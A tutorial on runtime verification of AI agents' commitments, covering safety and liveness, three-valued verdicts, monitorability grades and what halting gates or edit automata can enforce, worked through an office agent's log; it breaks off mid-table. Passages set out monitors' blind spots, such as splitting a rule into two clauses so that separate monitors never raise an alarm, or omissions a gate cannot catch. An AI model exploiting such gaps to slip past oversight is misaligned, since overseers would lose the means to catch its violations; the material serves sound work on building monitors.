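# Which commitments of an AI agent can be checked from a finite log

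## Commitments, logs and verdicts

Runtime verification checks a system against a written rule while the system runs. A separate program, the monitor, reads events as they happen and compares them with the rule. It needs neither the system's source code nor a model of its inner workings. This suits AI agents built on large language models, because nobody can yet fully read their inner workings but their messages and tool calls are easy to record. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) says the monitor should raise an alarm when the system's behaviour violates the rule and confirm correctness when the behaviour so far guarantees it.

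Both jobs meet the same obstacle. A monitor has seen only what the agent has done up to now, while many of the rules people want an agent to follow cover its whole future. How much a finite record can settle depends on the rule, and the wording of a rule is a poor guide to the answer. (AI laboratories also use the word "monitorability" for how well an observer can read a model's behaviour off its written reasoning, which is what Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, measure and what Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to report, but that is another matter.)

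### An office agent and its log

Take an agent that answers requests, makes payments and has one report to file. By 09:25 on a morning before the report is due, its monitor has this record:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | request 1 arrives |
| 09:04 | the agent answers request 1 |
| 09:05 | a manager approves a payment |
| 09:06 | the agent makes the payment |
| 09:10 | request 2 arrives |
| 09:25 | the clock reads 09:25; nothing else has happened |

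The agent has six commitments:

- (A) Never pay without prior approval.
- (B) File the report at some point.
- (C) Answer every request eventually.
- (D) Answer every request within 10 minutes.
- (E) File the report by 17:00 on Friday.
- (F) Answer each request within 10 minutes with probability at least 95%.

Rules about order, like A, and about time windows, like D, are common in practice. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) finds both among the binding obligations of defence staff work, where language-model agents are starting to give decision support. The paper checks both kinds of rule against a single stream of events much like the one above.

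### Runs, commitments and the three verdicts

A log is the finite, time-stamped record of the events a monitor has observed so far. A run is the agent's whole behaviour, modelled as an infinite sequence of events, so every log is the beginning, or prefix, of many possible runs. Clock readings count as events, so the last line belongs in the table.

A commitment is a rule that each run either keeps or breaks. Formally, it is the set of runs that keep it. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a "property" of a computer program in the same way. A program has a property if every run it can produce is in the set, so establishing this requires knowing which runs the program can produce. A monitor has the narrower task of judging one run from only its beginning.

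Every agent stops sooner or later, but its runs can still be treated as infinite. In *Liveness*, an online tutorial, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport acknowledges this but defends infinite runs as a convenient abstraction, like the infinite set of integers, which nobody can ever write down in full. Alpern and Schneider extend a run that ends by repeating its final state forever. In the office, the equivalent is a clock that keeps ticking while nothing else happens. If somebody switches the agent off for good with request 2 unanswered, the resulting run breaks C.

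A growing log is a finite observation of infinite behaviour, as *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) explains, so it is a mistake to judge the log as if it were complete. Temporal logic has a variant for finite sequences, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods for language-model agents, uses for finite plans. The variant suits plans because they have a last step. If it were applied to a growing log, commitment C would count as broken at 09:00, kept at 09:04, broken again at 09:10, and kept once more if the agent eventually handled request 2. B would count as broken all morning although the agent has missed nothing.

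Their remedy, and the usual one in the field, is to keep infinite runs and allow the monitor to withhold judgement. Write u for a log, w for an infinite continuation, and uw for the run that results from joining the two. For a commitment P, the verdict on u is

- *kept*, if uw is in P for every w;
- *broken*, if uw is in P for no w;
- *open*, in all other cases.

A log with the verdict kept is a good prefix for P, and a log with the verdict broken is a bad prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed this three-valued reading for temporal logic. Their paper *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* credits the two notions of prefix to Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. It also argues that a monitor with only two answers misleads its users, because a tester needs to know whether a rule is safely fulfilled or merely unbroken so far.

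The verdicts kept and broken are final, because any extension of a good prefix is good and any extension of a bad prefix is bad. Each such verdict therefore has an earliest moment, and Bauer and colleagues build monitors that report at exactly that moment. "Open" means that there is no verdict, and it does not combine with other verdicts the way truth values do. At 09:25, "the agent files the report at some point" and "the agent never files the report" are both open, but joining them with "or" gives a result that is kept, since every run does one or the other. B and A are also both open at 09:25, and the result of joining them with "or" is still open.

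In these definitions, "every" covers all conceivable sequences of events, including ones this agent would never produce. Someone who knows the agent's program may be able to infer that it will never file the report. Lamport's tutorial also allows for this, and adds that an observer who sees only the execution cannot make that inference.

### Always, eventually, until

Monitors need rules in a precise notation, and the most common one is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. Three of them carry most of the load:

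- *Eventually*, ◇φ: φ is true now or at some later moment.
- *Always*, □φ: φ is true now and at every later moment.
- *Until*, φ U ψ: ψ is true now or at some later moment, and φ is true at every moment before that.

"Always" (□) can be defined in terms of "eventually" (◇), since □φ means the same as ¬◇¬φ, or φ always holds exactly when it never fails. For example, if it does not always rain, then eventually it stops raining. Writing about the paper *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'*, Lamport recalls a seminar around 1978 whose members got confused because the operators mean what the words mean to ordinary people.

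In this notation, B is ◇report, and C is □(request → ◇answer), where the answer is to that request. D is C with a bound on the inner operator, □(request → ◇≤10 min answer). E is B with a bound.

A takes more care. The first attempt would be ¬pay U approval, "no payment until there is an approval". Bauer and colleagues discuss a rule of just this form, in which nothing bad may happen before a program has called its initialisation function, and they point out that once the call has come the rule is true whatever happens afterwards. Read that way, A would earn the verdict kept at 09:05, and the agent could spend the rest of the day paying whomever it liked. The office presumably wants a fresh approval for each payment, so the ban has to come back after every payment:

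(¬pay W approval) ∧ □(pay → ○(¬pay W approval))

Here ○ means "at the next moment", and W is a weaker form of "until" that doesn't require an approval if no payment is ever made. With the ordinary "until", U, an agent that never paid anybody would break the rule if no approval came. From here on, A has this stricter meaning.

### Refutable, confirmable and liveness commitments

The main classification of commitments goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which is about programs that run several processes at once. Lamport wrote that proving such a program correct requires proving two essentially different types of property. A safety property "states that something will not happen", for example that the program never stops with a wrong output. A liveness property "states that something must happen", for example that the program stops. Later authors,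 including Alpern and Schneider, described safety as a "bad thing" not happening and liveness as a "good thing" happening, and this wording is still used.

*A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) presents safety and liveness as generalisations of what Robert Floyd had proved about single-process programs ten years before the original paper. Lamport had to generalise because few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to terminate. The names came from Petri nets, a diagram notation for concurrent systems. Lamport gave the first rigorous definition of safety in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider gave the first one of liveness in 1985.

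The rigorous versions refer to prefixes instead of good and bad things. A commitment is *refutable* (a safety property) if every run that breaks it has a bad prefix. This means the violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing later can undo it. A commitment is *confirmable* (a guarantee or co-safety property) if every run that keeps it has a good prefix. A commitment is confirmable exactly when its negation is refutable.

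A *liveness* commitment has no bad prefix, so every log has some continuation that keeps the commitment. Alpern and Schneider argue for this definition by pointing out that if some log were beyond repair, that log would itself be a bad thing, and a rule that forbids a bad thing is at least partly a safety property. The same paper proves that every commitment is a combination of a refutable commitment and a liveness commitment. It places no restriction on the good thing that a liveness commitment requires, which need not be a single event. For example, "the agent makes progress infinitely often" is a liveness commitment whose good thing consists of infinitely many events.

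The only refutable liveness commitment is the empty one, which every run keeps. However, many commitments are both confirmable and liveness commitments.

### The verdicts at 09:25

| Commitment | Verdict at 09:25 | Which log would break it? | Which log would confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | one with a payment that lacks its own approval | none |
| B | open | none | one with the report filed |
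| C | open | none | none |
| D | broken | one with a request still unanswered after 10 minutes | none |
| E | open | one that passes 17:00 on Friday without the report | one with the report filed in time |
| F | needs statistics | no single log | no single log |

D is the only commitment that has failed. Request 2 came at 09:10, so the agent had until 09:20 to answer, and the log became a bad prefix as soon as that deadline passed. An answer at 09:30 would not change the verdict. The monitor needs the current time to reach this verdict, because the log shows no action by the agent since 09:06, and a list of events alone would not show how long request 2 had been waiting. The verdict also assumes that the log is complete. If the agent answered by 09:20 in a phone call that nobody recorded, the verdict "broken" is wrong.

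The payment at 09:06 was approved at 09:05, so A has not been broken so far. No finite log can establish that A will never be broken, because an unapproved payment can follow any number of approved ones. E is the only commitment whose verdict has a latest possible date. Whatever the agent does, the monitor will have reported E as kept or broken once the clock has passed 17:00 on Friday.

F is a different kind of statement from D, although it looks like a slightly weaker version of it. D is true or false of a run, whereas F is about the probability that the agent answers on time, so no single run can make it true or false. The log shows one request answered on time and one not. This is weak evidence against F, because even if each answer independently had exactly a 95% chance of being on time, about one pair of requests in ten would include at least one late answer (1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.098).

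F also differs from a rule about observed rates, such as "at most 5% of the answers in any one week are late". That rule is still a set of runs, although it is awkward to write as a plain temporal formula. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, distinguishes "an alarm fires within k steps", which temporal logic expresses directly, from a bound on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window, for which the logic needs some way to count. Probabilistic rules are hard to avoid for language-model agents, which can respond differently to the same input. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* treats the safety of these agents as entirely a matter of probability.

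The remaining commitments, B and C, are both liveness commitments that were open at 09:25, but they differ in which verdicts a monitor can eventually reach. B has many good prefixes, because once the agent files the report, the monitor can declare the commitment kept and stop watching. The monitor can never declare B broken, because no log is a bad prefix for it. Even after ten years without a report, the agent could still file one the next morning.

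For C, neither announcement is possible. Any log contains finitely many requests, so the agent could go on to answer all those still outstanding, and no further request might arrive. That run keeps C, so the log is not a bad prefix. It is not a good prefix either, because another request could arrive and the agent could ignore it forever, which would break C. C is therefore open on every log, including the one at 09:04, when the agent had answered every request so far. Amjad and colleagues give the same argument in symbols and conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for this rule.

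Some liveness commitments can be checked from a finite log. A liveness commitment has no bad prefixes, so no finite log can show that it was broken, but it may have good prefixes, which show that it was kept. A commitment to produce a single report has good prefixes, while a commitment to answer an unending series of requests has none.

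## The view that only refutable commitments can be checked

On the strictest view of monitoring, a monitor reports a violation when the log proves that the agent has broken a commitment, and reports nothing else. Kim, Kannan and colleagues (2002), in *Computational Analysis of Run-time Monitoring*, follow this view and define only refutable commitments as monitorable. Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, goes further and counts every refutable commitment as monitorable.

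The case for the view rests on the value of such an alarm. Every violation of a refutable commitment has a bad prefix, so a monitor that reads every event will reach that prefix after a finite time. There is then no reason, as Roşu puts it, to wait for a better future. Anybody can check the log that set off the alarm, and there are no false alarms as long as the log is accurate.

Many of these alarms also need little memory. Roşu shows that every refutable commitment amounts to a condition that the past must satisfy at every moment. For A, the condition is that whenever the agent pays, a manager has given an approval since the previous payment. One bit of memory is enough to check this. The approval at 09:05 sets the bit, the payment at 09:06 clears it, and a payment made while the bit is unset triggers the alarm.

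In *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, Kannan, Kim and colleagues (2019) recall that they chose a logic of the past for MaC, an early monitoring framework, because they wanted to detect violations of safety properties and avoid reasoning about the future. Violations of safety properties always show in a finite log. The MaC monitor handles each event in time proportional to the length of the rule, regardless of the length of the log.

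The view also fits many of the rules people write for AI agents. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces the rules in agent "skills", which are packaged instructions for a kind of task, and finds that these rules naturally take the form of safety properties. Typical rules allow an action only after a certain check, or forbid data from ever flowing to a certain place.

### Closed sets and dense sets

With r for a run, and with u for a log and w for a continuation as before, the 1985 definitions by Alpern and Schneider read:

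- P is *refutable* if every run r outside P has a prefix u such that uw is outside P for every w;
- P is a *liveness* commitment if for every log u there is some w such that uw is in P.

In the second definition, the choice of w may depend on u. Alpern and Schneider considered a stricter version, under which any run that keeps P must still keep it when any log is placed in front. B meets this requirement because a run that contains a report still contains it whatever comes before. C does not, because a run with no requests keeps C, but placing the office log, with its unanswered request 2, in front of that run breaks C. Alpern and Schneider rejected the stricter version because they thought a promise to answer every request should count as liveness.

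Both definitions have a geometric meaning, which Alpern and Schneider credit to the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin. Two runs are close if they share a long prefix. Amjad and colleagues define the distance between two different runs as 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of events they share before they first differ. Two runs that begin with the six entries of the office log and differ at the seventh are 1/64 apart.

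A set of runs is *closed* if it contains every run that its members approach arbitrarily closely. The refutable commitments are exactly the closed sets. Suppose P is closed and the run r breaks it. The members of P cannot come arbitrarily close to r, so for some n none of them shares r's first n events, and those n events form a bad prefix. Conversely, suppose every run that breaks P has a bad prefix. No member of P shares that prefix, so the members of P cannot come arbitrarily close to any run that breaks P, and P is closed.

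A set of runs is *dense* if, for every run, some member of the set shares an arbitrarily long prefix with it. A dense commitment is therefore one that the agent can still keep after any log. The liveness commitments are exactly the dense sets.

The set of runs that keep B is not closed. In one run the agent files the report on day 1, in another it files on day 2, and so on. All of these runs keep B, but the later the agent files, the longer the run agrees with the one in which it never files. The sequence therefore converges to a run that breaks B, and no finite log separates that run from all the runs that keep B. This cannot happen with A, because an unapproved payment has a definite position in a run, and every run close enough to that one contains the same payment.

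### The refutable half of a commitment

Many commitments belong to neither class, but Alpern and Schneider proved that each of them splits into one of each kind.

**Theorem 1.** Every commitment P is the intersection of a refutable commitment and a liveness commitment.

The proof below uses the same two sets as the short version in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003). Let P̄, the closure of P, be the set of runs in which every prefix can be extended to a run that keeps P. P̄ contains P. It is also refutable, because any run outside P̄ has a prefix that cannot be extended to a run that keeps P, and every run with that prefix is also outside P̄.

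Now let L consist of all runs that are in P or outside P̄. The runs that P̄ and L have in common are

P̄ ∩ L = (P̄ ∩ P) ∪ (P̄ ∩ ¬P̄) = P ∪ ∅ = P.

We still have to show that L is a liveness commitment. Take any log u. If u has a continuation that keeps P, the resulting run is in P and therefore in L. If no continuation keeps P, every run that begins with u is outside P̄ and therefore in L. So u has a continuation in L in both cases, which completes the proof. Amjad and colleagues have since verified the theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

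One example is the rule "no payment until approval, and approval does come", or ¬pay U approval. Unlike A, this rule lapses after the first approval. Alpern and Schneider also use "until" rules of this form as their example. The closure is the weaker rule ¬pay W approval, which allows every run without a payment before the first approval, including runs with no payment and no approval. The liveness half is "approval eventually comes", or ◇approval.

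The construction in the proof gives a slightly looser liveness half. It allows runs that follow the rule and runs in which a payment comes before any approval, so it is equivalent to ◇(approval ∨ pay). Either version works, since the safety half already excludes early payments.

| Log so far | No payment before approval | Approval comes | Whole commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither approval nor payment | open | open | open |
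| approval first | kept | kept | kept |
| payment first | broken | open | broken |

The monitor can enforce the ban on early payments, but it can do nothing about an agent that waits forever for an approval that never comes, even though that run also breaks the commitment.

*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) gives a mechanical procedure for making this split. It describes a commitment by a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an endless run and accepts it if the machine passes through certain states, called accepting states, infinitely often. The procedure produces the refutable half by deleting every state from which the machine cannot reach an accepting state and making all the remaining states accepting. It produces the liveness half by deleting the same states, adding a new accepting state that the machine never leaves, and sending every missing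 transition there.

The machine for the payment rule has a waiting state and an accepting state, which it enters on approval. The waiting state has no transition for a payment. Making the waiting state accepting gives ¬pay W approval. Sending the early payment to the new state instead gives ◇(approval ∨ pay), the same formula as before.

*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) remarks that testing the two halves independently sometimes causes problems, and the payment rule is an example. An agent that never pays satisfies the first half. An agent that pays immediately without asking anyone satisfies the looser form of the liveness half. If no approval ever comes, neither agent has kept the rule.

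### Two clauses that no log can break

Alpern and Schneider report that Plotkin was unhappy with this definition of liveness because two liveness commitments joined by "and" do not always form another liveness commitment. Their second theorem shows the extent of this problem.

**Theorem 2.** If at least two different events are possible, every commitment P is the intersection of two liveness commitments.

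For the proof, pick two events a and b. Let Lₐ be the set of runs that end in an endless repetition of a, and L_b the set of runs that end in an endless repetition of b. Both are liveness commitments, since any log can go on with nothing but a, or nothing but b. They have no run in common. Adding runs to a liveness commitment leaves it a liveness commitment, so P ∪ Lₐ and P ∪ L_b are liveness commitments as well. Their intersection is

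(P ∪ Lₐ) ∩ (P ∪ L_b) = P ∪ (Lₐ ∩ L_b) = P.

Nothing in the proof depends on P, so it also covers commitments that are perfectly easy to refute. Any two liveness commitments that exclude each other can play the parts of Lₐ and L_b, and this makes it possible to state the result in ordinary language. Suppose the office replaces A with two clauses:

1. No payment without its own approval, unless the agent at some point stops acting for good.
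2. No payment without its own approval, unless the agent goes on acting forever.

An agent cannot both stop acting for good and go on acting forever, so one of the two exceptions always fails, and the two clauses together are equivalent to A. If the approval at 09:05 had never come, the payment at 09:06 would have violated A immediately. Clause 1 would still be open because the agent might stop, and clause 2 would still be open because it might carry on forever. Two monitors, each checking one clause, would therefore never report a violation, whatever the agent did next.

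So it matters whether a monitor checks a set of rules together or each clause separately. A single monitor for both clauses would raise the alarm at 09:06. Splitting a rule is harmless when every clause is refutable, because a run that breaks the rule must break some clause, and the run has a bad prefix for that clause.

### Violations that no algorithm can recognise

The definition of a refutable commitment requires that a bad prefix exist, but not that anyone can recognise it. Kim and colleagues built an example from the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. A similar commitment for an office agent would be "never send a client a program that runs forever". This commitment is refutable because the log becomes a bad prefix as soon as the agent sends such a program. But no algorithm can recognise every program that runs forever, so no monitor can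 detect every violation.

They therefore also require the bad prefixes to be recursively enumerable. This means that some algorithm eventually accepts every bad prefix and never accepts any other log, though it may run forever on those other logs. Falcone et al., in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, credit the requirement to Viswanathan and Kim (2005), in *Foundations for the Run-Time Monitoring of Reactive Systems*. The opposite rule, "never send a client a program that stops", meets the condition because the monitor can run each program and raise the alarm if it stops, though this may take arbitrarily long.

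Even where an algorithm exists, there is no limit on how much computation checking can take. Roşu proves that monitoring a refutable commitment can be as hard as any problem about membership in a set of numbers. The difficulty also depends on the notation. Kim and colleagues show that if the rule is written in CCS, a language for describing processes that run side by side, deciding whether a log conforms to it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The office's rules are much easier to check. A needs one bit of memory, and D needs a list of unanswered requests with their arrival times.

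### Halting the agent

Kannan and colleagues observe that when a monitor only raises an alarm, human operators may be too slow to respond, or may lack the understanding or access to do anything useful. The obvious next step is to connect the alarm to an off switch.

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it sees each step just before the program takes it and has no power except to stop the program. The answer follows from three limits on such a monitor:

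- It judges one run at a time. It cannot enforce a ban on information flow, because whether one value reveals another depends on what happens in other possible runs. F is out of reach for a similar reason.
- It does not know the future, and the run may end at any moment. It cannot let a forbidden beginning pass in the hope of a good ending.
- If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

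Any policy that meets all three conditions is refutable, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only refutable policies. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money for a service. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller can still do nothing.

Several such monitors running side by side enforce all their policies, so an office can add rules one at a time. However, a monitor may cause the agent to break a commitment that the monitor doesn't enforce. For example, a monitor that shuts the agent down at the first unapproved payment enforces A, but if request 2 is still waiting and nobody restarts the agent, the shutdown breaks C.

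The converse of the result fails, because halting cannot enforce some refutable commitments. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can stop the program, but the wait continues. D has this form. The monitor could have detected at 09:19 that request 2 was about to become overdue, but switching the agent off would only have made the violation certain. If the limit counted the agent's own steps instead of minutes, halting would work. Ray (2026) notes in *What Can Be Enforced?* that later research on enforcement separates the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

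### Withholding and inserting actions

Five years after Schneider's paper, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker replied in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that the limit applies to monitors that can only halt a program, not to monitors in general. They require any monitor to be sound, meaning that everything the outside world sees obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that the monitor leaves the behaviour of an obedient program unchanged. A monitor that can only halt a program can meet both requirements for exactly those refutable policies that permit doing nothing and for which an algorithm can decide whether a finite sequence of actions is valid.

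They then also let the monitor suppress an action that the program attempts or insert one on the program's behalf, and they call such a monitor an edit automaton. Its basic technique resembles a database transaction. The program continues as if its actions had been carried out, but the monitor holds them back until the sequence so far is valid, then releases them all in order. If the sequence never becomes valid, the withheld actions are never carried out.

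This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. They also judge finite sequences valid or invalid, as if the program had stopped at that point. A policy is a renewal property if an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. Every refutable policy is a renewal property, and so are some liveness policies. One of their examples is the policy that a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit.

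The monitor can handle B in the same way, with one change. It withholds everything the agent does until the agent files the report, then releases the whole sequence. The office has to accept an empty record as valid, because it will receive nothing else if the agent never files the report. This makes the agent's other work conditional on the report but doesn't make the agent write it. To guarantee the report, the monitor would have to insert one, which it can do only if it can produce the report itself.

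C is out of reach even for this monitor. Ligatti and colleagues consider a system that must eventually close every resource it opens, and a run in which it always opens the next one before closing the last. In the office this is the run

request 1, request 2, answer 1, request 3, answer 2, request 4, answer 3, …

The agent answers every request, so the run satisfies C. But from the first event on, at least one request is always waiting, so the monitor can never release what it holds. The technique would work if requests came one at a time.

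Withholding an action also works only if the action can wait. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, let the program receive a reply, and then decide that the email should never have gone out. Much of what AI agents do is like this. Ray studies gates that decide on each tool call before it has an effect that may be irreversible. Ray proves that such a gate, if it judges each condition in the policy correctly, can enforce only refutable policies, and only those that its memory can keep track of.

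An edit automaton can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding each payment back until its confirmation arrives. A gate can't, because it has to decide at once whether to let the payment through. If it does, it can't recall the payment later, and if it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an agent that was about to confirm.

*VIGIL*-style rules about permitted actions suit a gate well. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports on a gate that refuses a wrong booking and lets the agent continue. The gate can prevent the wrong action but cannot force the right one, so the remaining failures are omissions. The reply to Schneider is therefore correct in theory, but the old boundary still largely holds for agents with irreversible tools. Editing also does not change any verdict. B is still open while the monitor withholds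 the agent's work and waits for the report.

### Silence, and the promises left out

Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that a finite observation can show that a safety property has been violated but cannot in general show that it is satisfied. A long record of approved payments may be a good reason to trust the agent with A, but that is an inductive judgement, which none of the three verdicts can express.

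A few refutable commitments are not open to this objection. E is both refutable and confirmable, so a report filed by the deadline confirms that the agent kept it. A monitor that only sounds alarms would not report that either.

A defender of the alarm can answer that, when a rule forbids harm, people most need to hear about breaches. This is reasonable for A but weak for B, where the useful news is that the agent has filed the report. B is a liveness commitment with good prefixes, although Kim and colleagues call it obvious that monitoring cannot evaluate liveness properties.

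Excluding B looks even odder when we consider its negation, "The agent never files the report." This sentence is refutable, so on the strict view a monitor may watch for its violation. The monitor would raise an alarm when the agent files the report, which is also when B is fulfilled. On the strict view, then, a program that reads the log for this event can be a monitor for B's negation but not for B.

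*CaMeLoT* (2026) and *VIGIL* classify very similar policies for agents differently. In an example from *CaMeLoT*, an agent in a security operations centre must have a ticket for each incident, and must resolve or escalate the ticket before the agent finishes. The paper classes this as a liveness property and checks the agent's plan before it runs. *VIGIL* includes among its safety properties the requirement that an agent meet an obligation before it releases a document.

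The difference is whether the agent has to finish. If the log records when an agent finishes, one that finishes with an unresolved ticket produces a bad prefix, but one that never finishes and never resolves the ticket does not. By Theorem 1, the office can use an alarm to detect the first case, but it then has no check on the second.

Aceto and colleagues use a similar case to show that whether a commitment counts as checkable depends on the definition. The commitment "failure never occurs, and success eventually comes" is neither refutable nor confirmable. Schneider's criterion and Viswanathan and Kim's both exclude it, although a single failure would prove it broken. A wider definition, which Aceto and colleagues attribute to Pnueli and Zaks, includes it.

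## The view that a commitment is checkable while a verdict can still be reached

Suppose the office joins A and B into one commitment, to never pay without prior approval and to file the report at some point. Like the rule about failure and success, this commitment is neither refutable nor confirmable. A run in which the agent pays only with prior approval but never files the report breaks the commitment without producing a bad prefix. A run that keeps the commitment has no good prefix, because an unapproved payment could always follow. A monitor is still useful here, since a single unapproved payment would show that the commitment had been broken.

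The wider view counts a commitment as checkable as long as some continuation of the log would lead to a verdict. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks formalized this in 2006, in a paper on a specification language for hardware. Under their definition, a commitment P is monitorable at a log u if there is a finite continuation v such that uv is a good or a bad prefix for P.

This leaves open which logs must pass the test for P to count as monitorable. Aceto and colleagues find two readings in the literature. Most later authors require every log to pass. Pnueli and Zaks probably intended the weaker reading, that one passing log is enough, because they call a commitment non-monitorable only if every log fails.

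Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart chose the stronger reading, and they call a log that fails it *ugly*, meaning that no finite continuation of it is a good or a bad prefix. An ugly log will stay open whatever happens, but many open logs are not ugly. At 09:25, B and C are both open. One report would settle B, but nothing would settle C, so only B's monitor is worth leaving on.

### Three grades and the frontier

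The two readings, together with a more demanding one, give three grades. A commitment is

- *weakly monitorable* if at least one log is a good or a bad prefix for it;
- *monitorable* if every log has a finite continuation that is a good or a bad prefix, so that there are no ugly logs;
- *completely monitorable* if every run has a good or a bad prefix.

Amjad and colleagues call the last grade strong monitorability, and they give a geometric test for each grade. The tests use the distance between runs from the previous section, under which two runs are close if they share a long prefix. The *frontier* of P consists of the runs that have neither a good nor a bad prefix. Arbitrarily close to such a run there are runs that keep P and runs that break it. Then P is

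- weakly monitorable if the frontier does not contain every run;
- monitorable if the frontier has an empty interior, which means that no log has all its continuations on the frontier;
- completely monitorable if the frontier is empty.

Only the test for the middle grade needs a proof. Suppose u is ugly, and take any run uw. A good or bad prefix of uw would either extend u, which is impossible because u is ugly, or be part of u, in which case u would already have a verdict. So every continuation of u lies on the frontier. Conversely, suppose every continuation of u lies on the frontier. If an extension uv were good or bad, every run through uv would be off the frontier. No such extension exists, so u is ugly. Volker Diekert and Martin Leucker published this test in 2014, and Amjad and colleagues reached it independently.

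For the office's commitment B, the frontier consists of the runs without a report. For A, it consists of all the runs that keep A, since a later payment could always break it. For C, it contains every run. If the clock readings continue until Friday evening, E has an empty frontier and is therefore completely monitorable. A commitment is completely monitorable exactly when it is both refutable and confirmable.

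Every refutable commitment is monitorable. Take any log u. If some continuation of u breaks the commitment, the resulting run has a bad prefix. Either that prefix extends u, so a verdict can still be reached, or u is already bad. If no continuation breaks the commitment, u is good. The same argument with good and bad swapped shows that confirmable commitments are monitorable too, so every commitment that is checkable under the strict view is also checkable under the wider one.

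On this view, if P and Q are monitorable, "P and Q" is also monitorable. Any log has a continuation that settles P. If that continuation refutes P, it also refutes "P and Q". If it confirms P, a further continuation settles Q, and therefore "P and Q". Negation only swaps confirmation and refutation, so "P or Q" is monitorable too. This is why A and B together are monitorable, and why a finite rulebook of refutable and confirmable clauses always is.

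The argument fails for infinitely many clauses. "The agent files at least n reports" is monitorable for every n, but an agent that keeps all these commitments files infinitely many reports, and no finite log can confirm or refute that. The weak grade can be lost by joining even two clauses. Amjad and colleagues give the example of "b infinitely often, or a at the second step" and "b infinitely often, or no a at the second step". Each has good prefixes, but joining them with "and" is equivalent to requiring b infinitely often, which no finite log can settle.

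### Three commitments worked through

The response commitment C does not meet even the weakest grade. As the first section argued, after any log the agent may still satisfy C by answering all outstanding requests and receiving no more, or violate it by ignoring a new request forever. C therefore has no good or bad prefixes, and every log, including the empty one, is ugly.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart found a commitment that is monitorable although it is neither refutable nor confirmable:

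((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ □p

Let p mean that the agent is working, q that it is waiting, and r that it hands its task to a colleague. The agent must then work or wait until it hands the task over, or else work forever.

- The commitment is not refutable. An agent that waits forever breaks it, but after any finite wait the agent could still hand over.
- It is not confirmable. An agent that works forever keeps it, but after any finite stretch of work the agent could stop without waiting or handing over, which would break it.
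- It is monitorable. If the agent has handed over after nothing but work and waiting, the log is good. If it has done none of the three things at some moment before a handover, the log is bad. In all other cases a handover at the next moment produces a good prefix.

The commitment "a infinitely often, or b at the second step", □◇a ∨ ○b, is only weakly monitorable. If b holds at the second step, the log is good. If it does not, the commitment depends on whether a occurs infinitely often, which no finite log can settle. A verdict is therefore possible until the second event, but if the monitor has not reached one by then, it never will.

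In *Towards Partial Monitoring*, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) describe a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear facility. Its radiation readings may stay low at first. If a high reading follows, the rover must eventually move to a decontamination zone. If a medium reading follows, it must keep inspecting tanks forever. A monitor can confirm the move after a high reading, but a medium reading makes the log ugly, meaning that no further entries could settle whether the rover kept its commitment. Most authors would reject the commitment because it has ugly logs, but Ferrando and Cardoso think that rejecting such commitments wastes useful monitors.

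Ferrando and Cardoso add a fourth verdict, "give up", for ugly logs. The rover's monitor then runs only while it can still reach a verdict, and afterwards frees its memory and computing power, which are scarce on a small robot. The suggestion fits Pnueli and Zaks's original definition well, because whether monitoring is still worthwhile depends on the log so far.

### From a formula to a monitor

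Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart build their three-verdict monitors from the Büchi automata of the previous section, in six steps:

1. Write down the formula φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Build a Büchi automaton for each. One accepts the runs that keep the commitment, the other the runs that break it.
3. Test every state of both automata for emptiness: is there any run that the automaton would accept if it started in this state? The answer is yes if the automaton can get from there to an accepting state that lies on a loop.
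4. Turn each automaton into a machine for finite logs whose accepting states are those that passed the test. The machine for φ now accepts a log exactly if some continuation keeps φ, and the machine for ¬φ accepts it exactly if some continuation breaks φ.
5. Make both machines deterministic, so that each log leads to exactly one state. The standard method creates a new state for every set of old states in which the machine might be.
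6. Run both machines side by side. If the machine for φ rejects the log, the verdict is broken. If the machine for ¬φ rejects it, the verdict is kept. If both accept, the verdict is open.

In the previous section's automaton for ¬pay U approval, an approval leads from the waiting state to the accepting state. A payment before approval now leads to a trap state, which the automaton never leaves, so that every log has a state. The waiting state passes the emptiness test because an approval could come next, but the trap state fails it.

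The automaton for the negation also starts in a waiting state, but here a payment leads to an accepting state and an approval to a trap. Its waiting state is accepting as well, because a run in which approval never comes breaks the rule. Again only the trap fails the test. Both machines are already deterministic, so step 5 changes nothing, and the combined machine has three states that a log can reach:

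| Log so far | Machine for the rule | Machine for its negation | Verdict |
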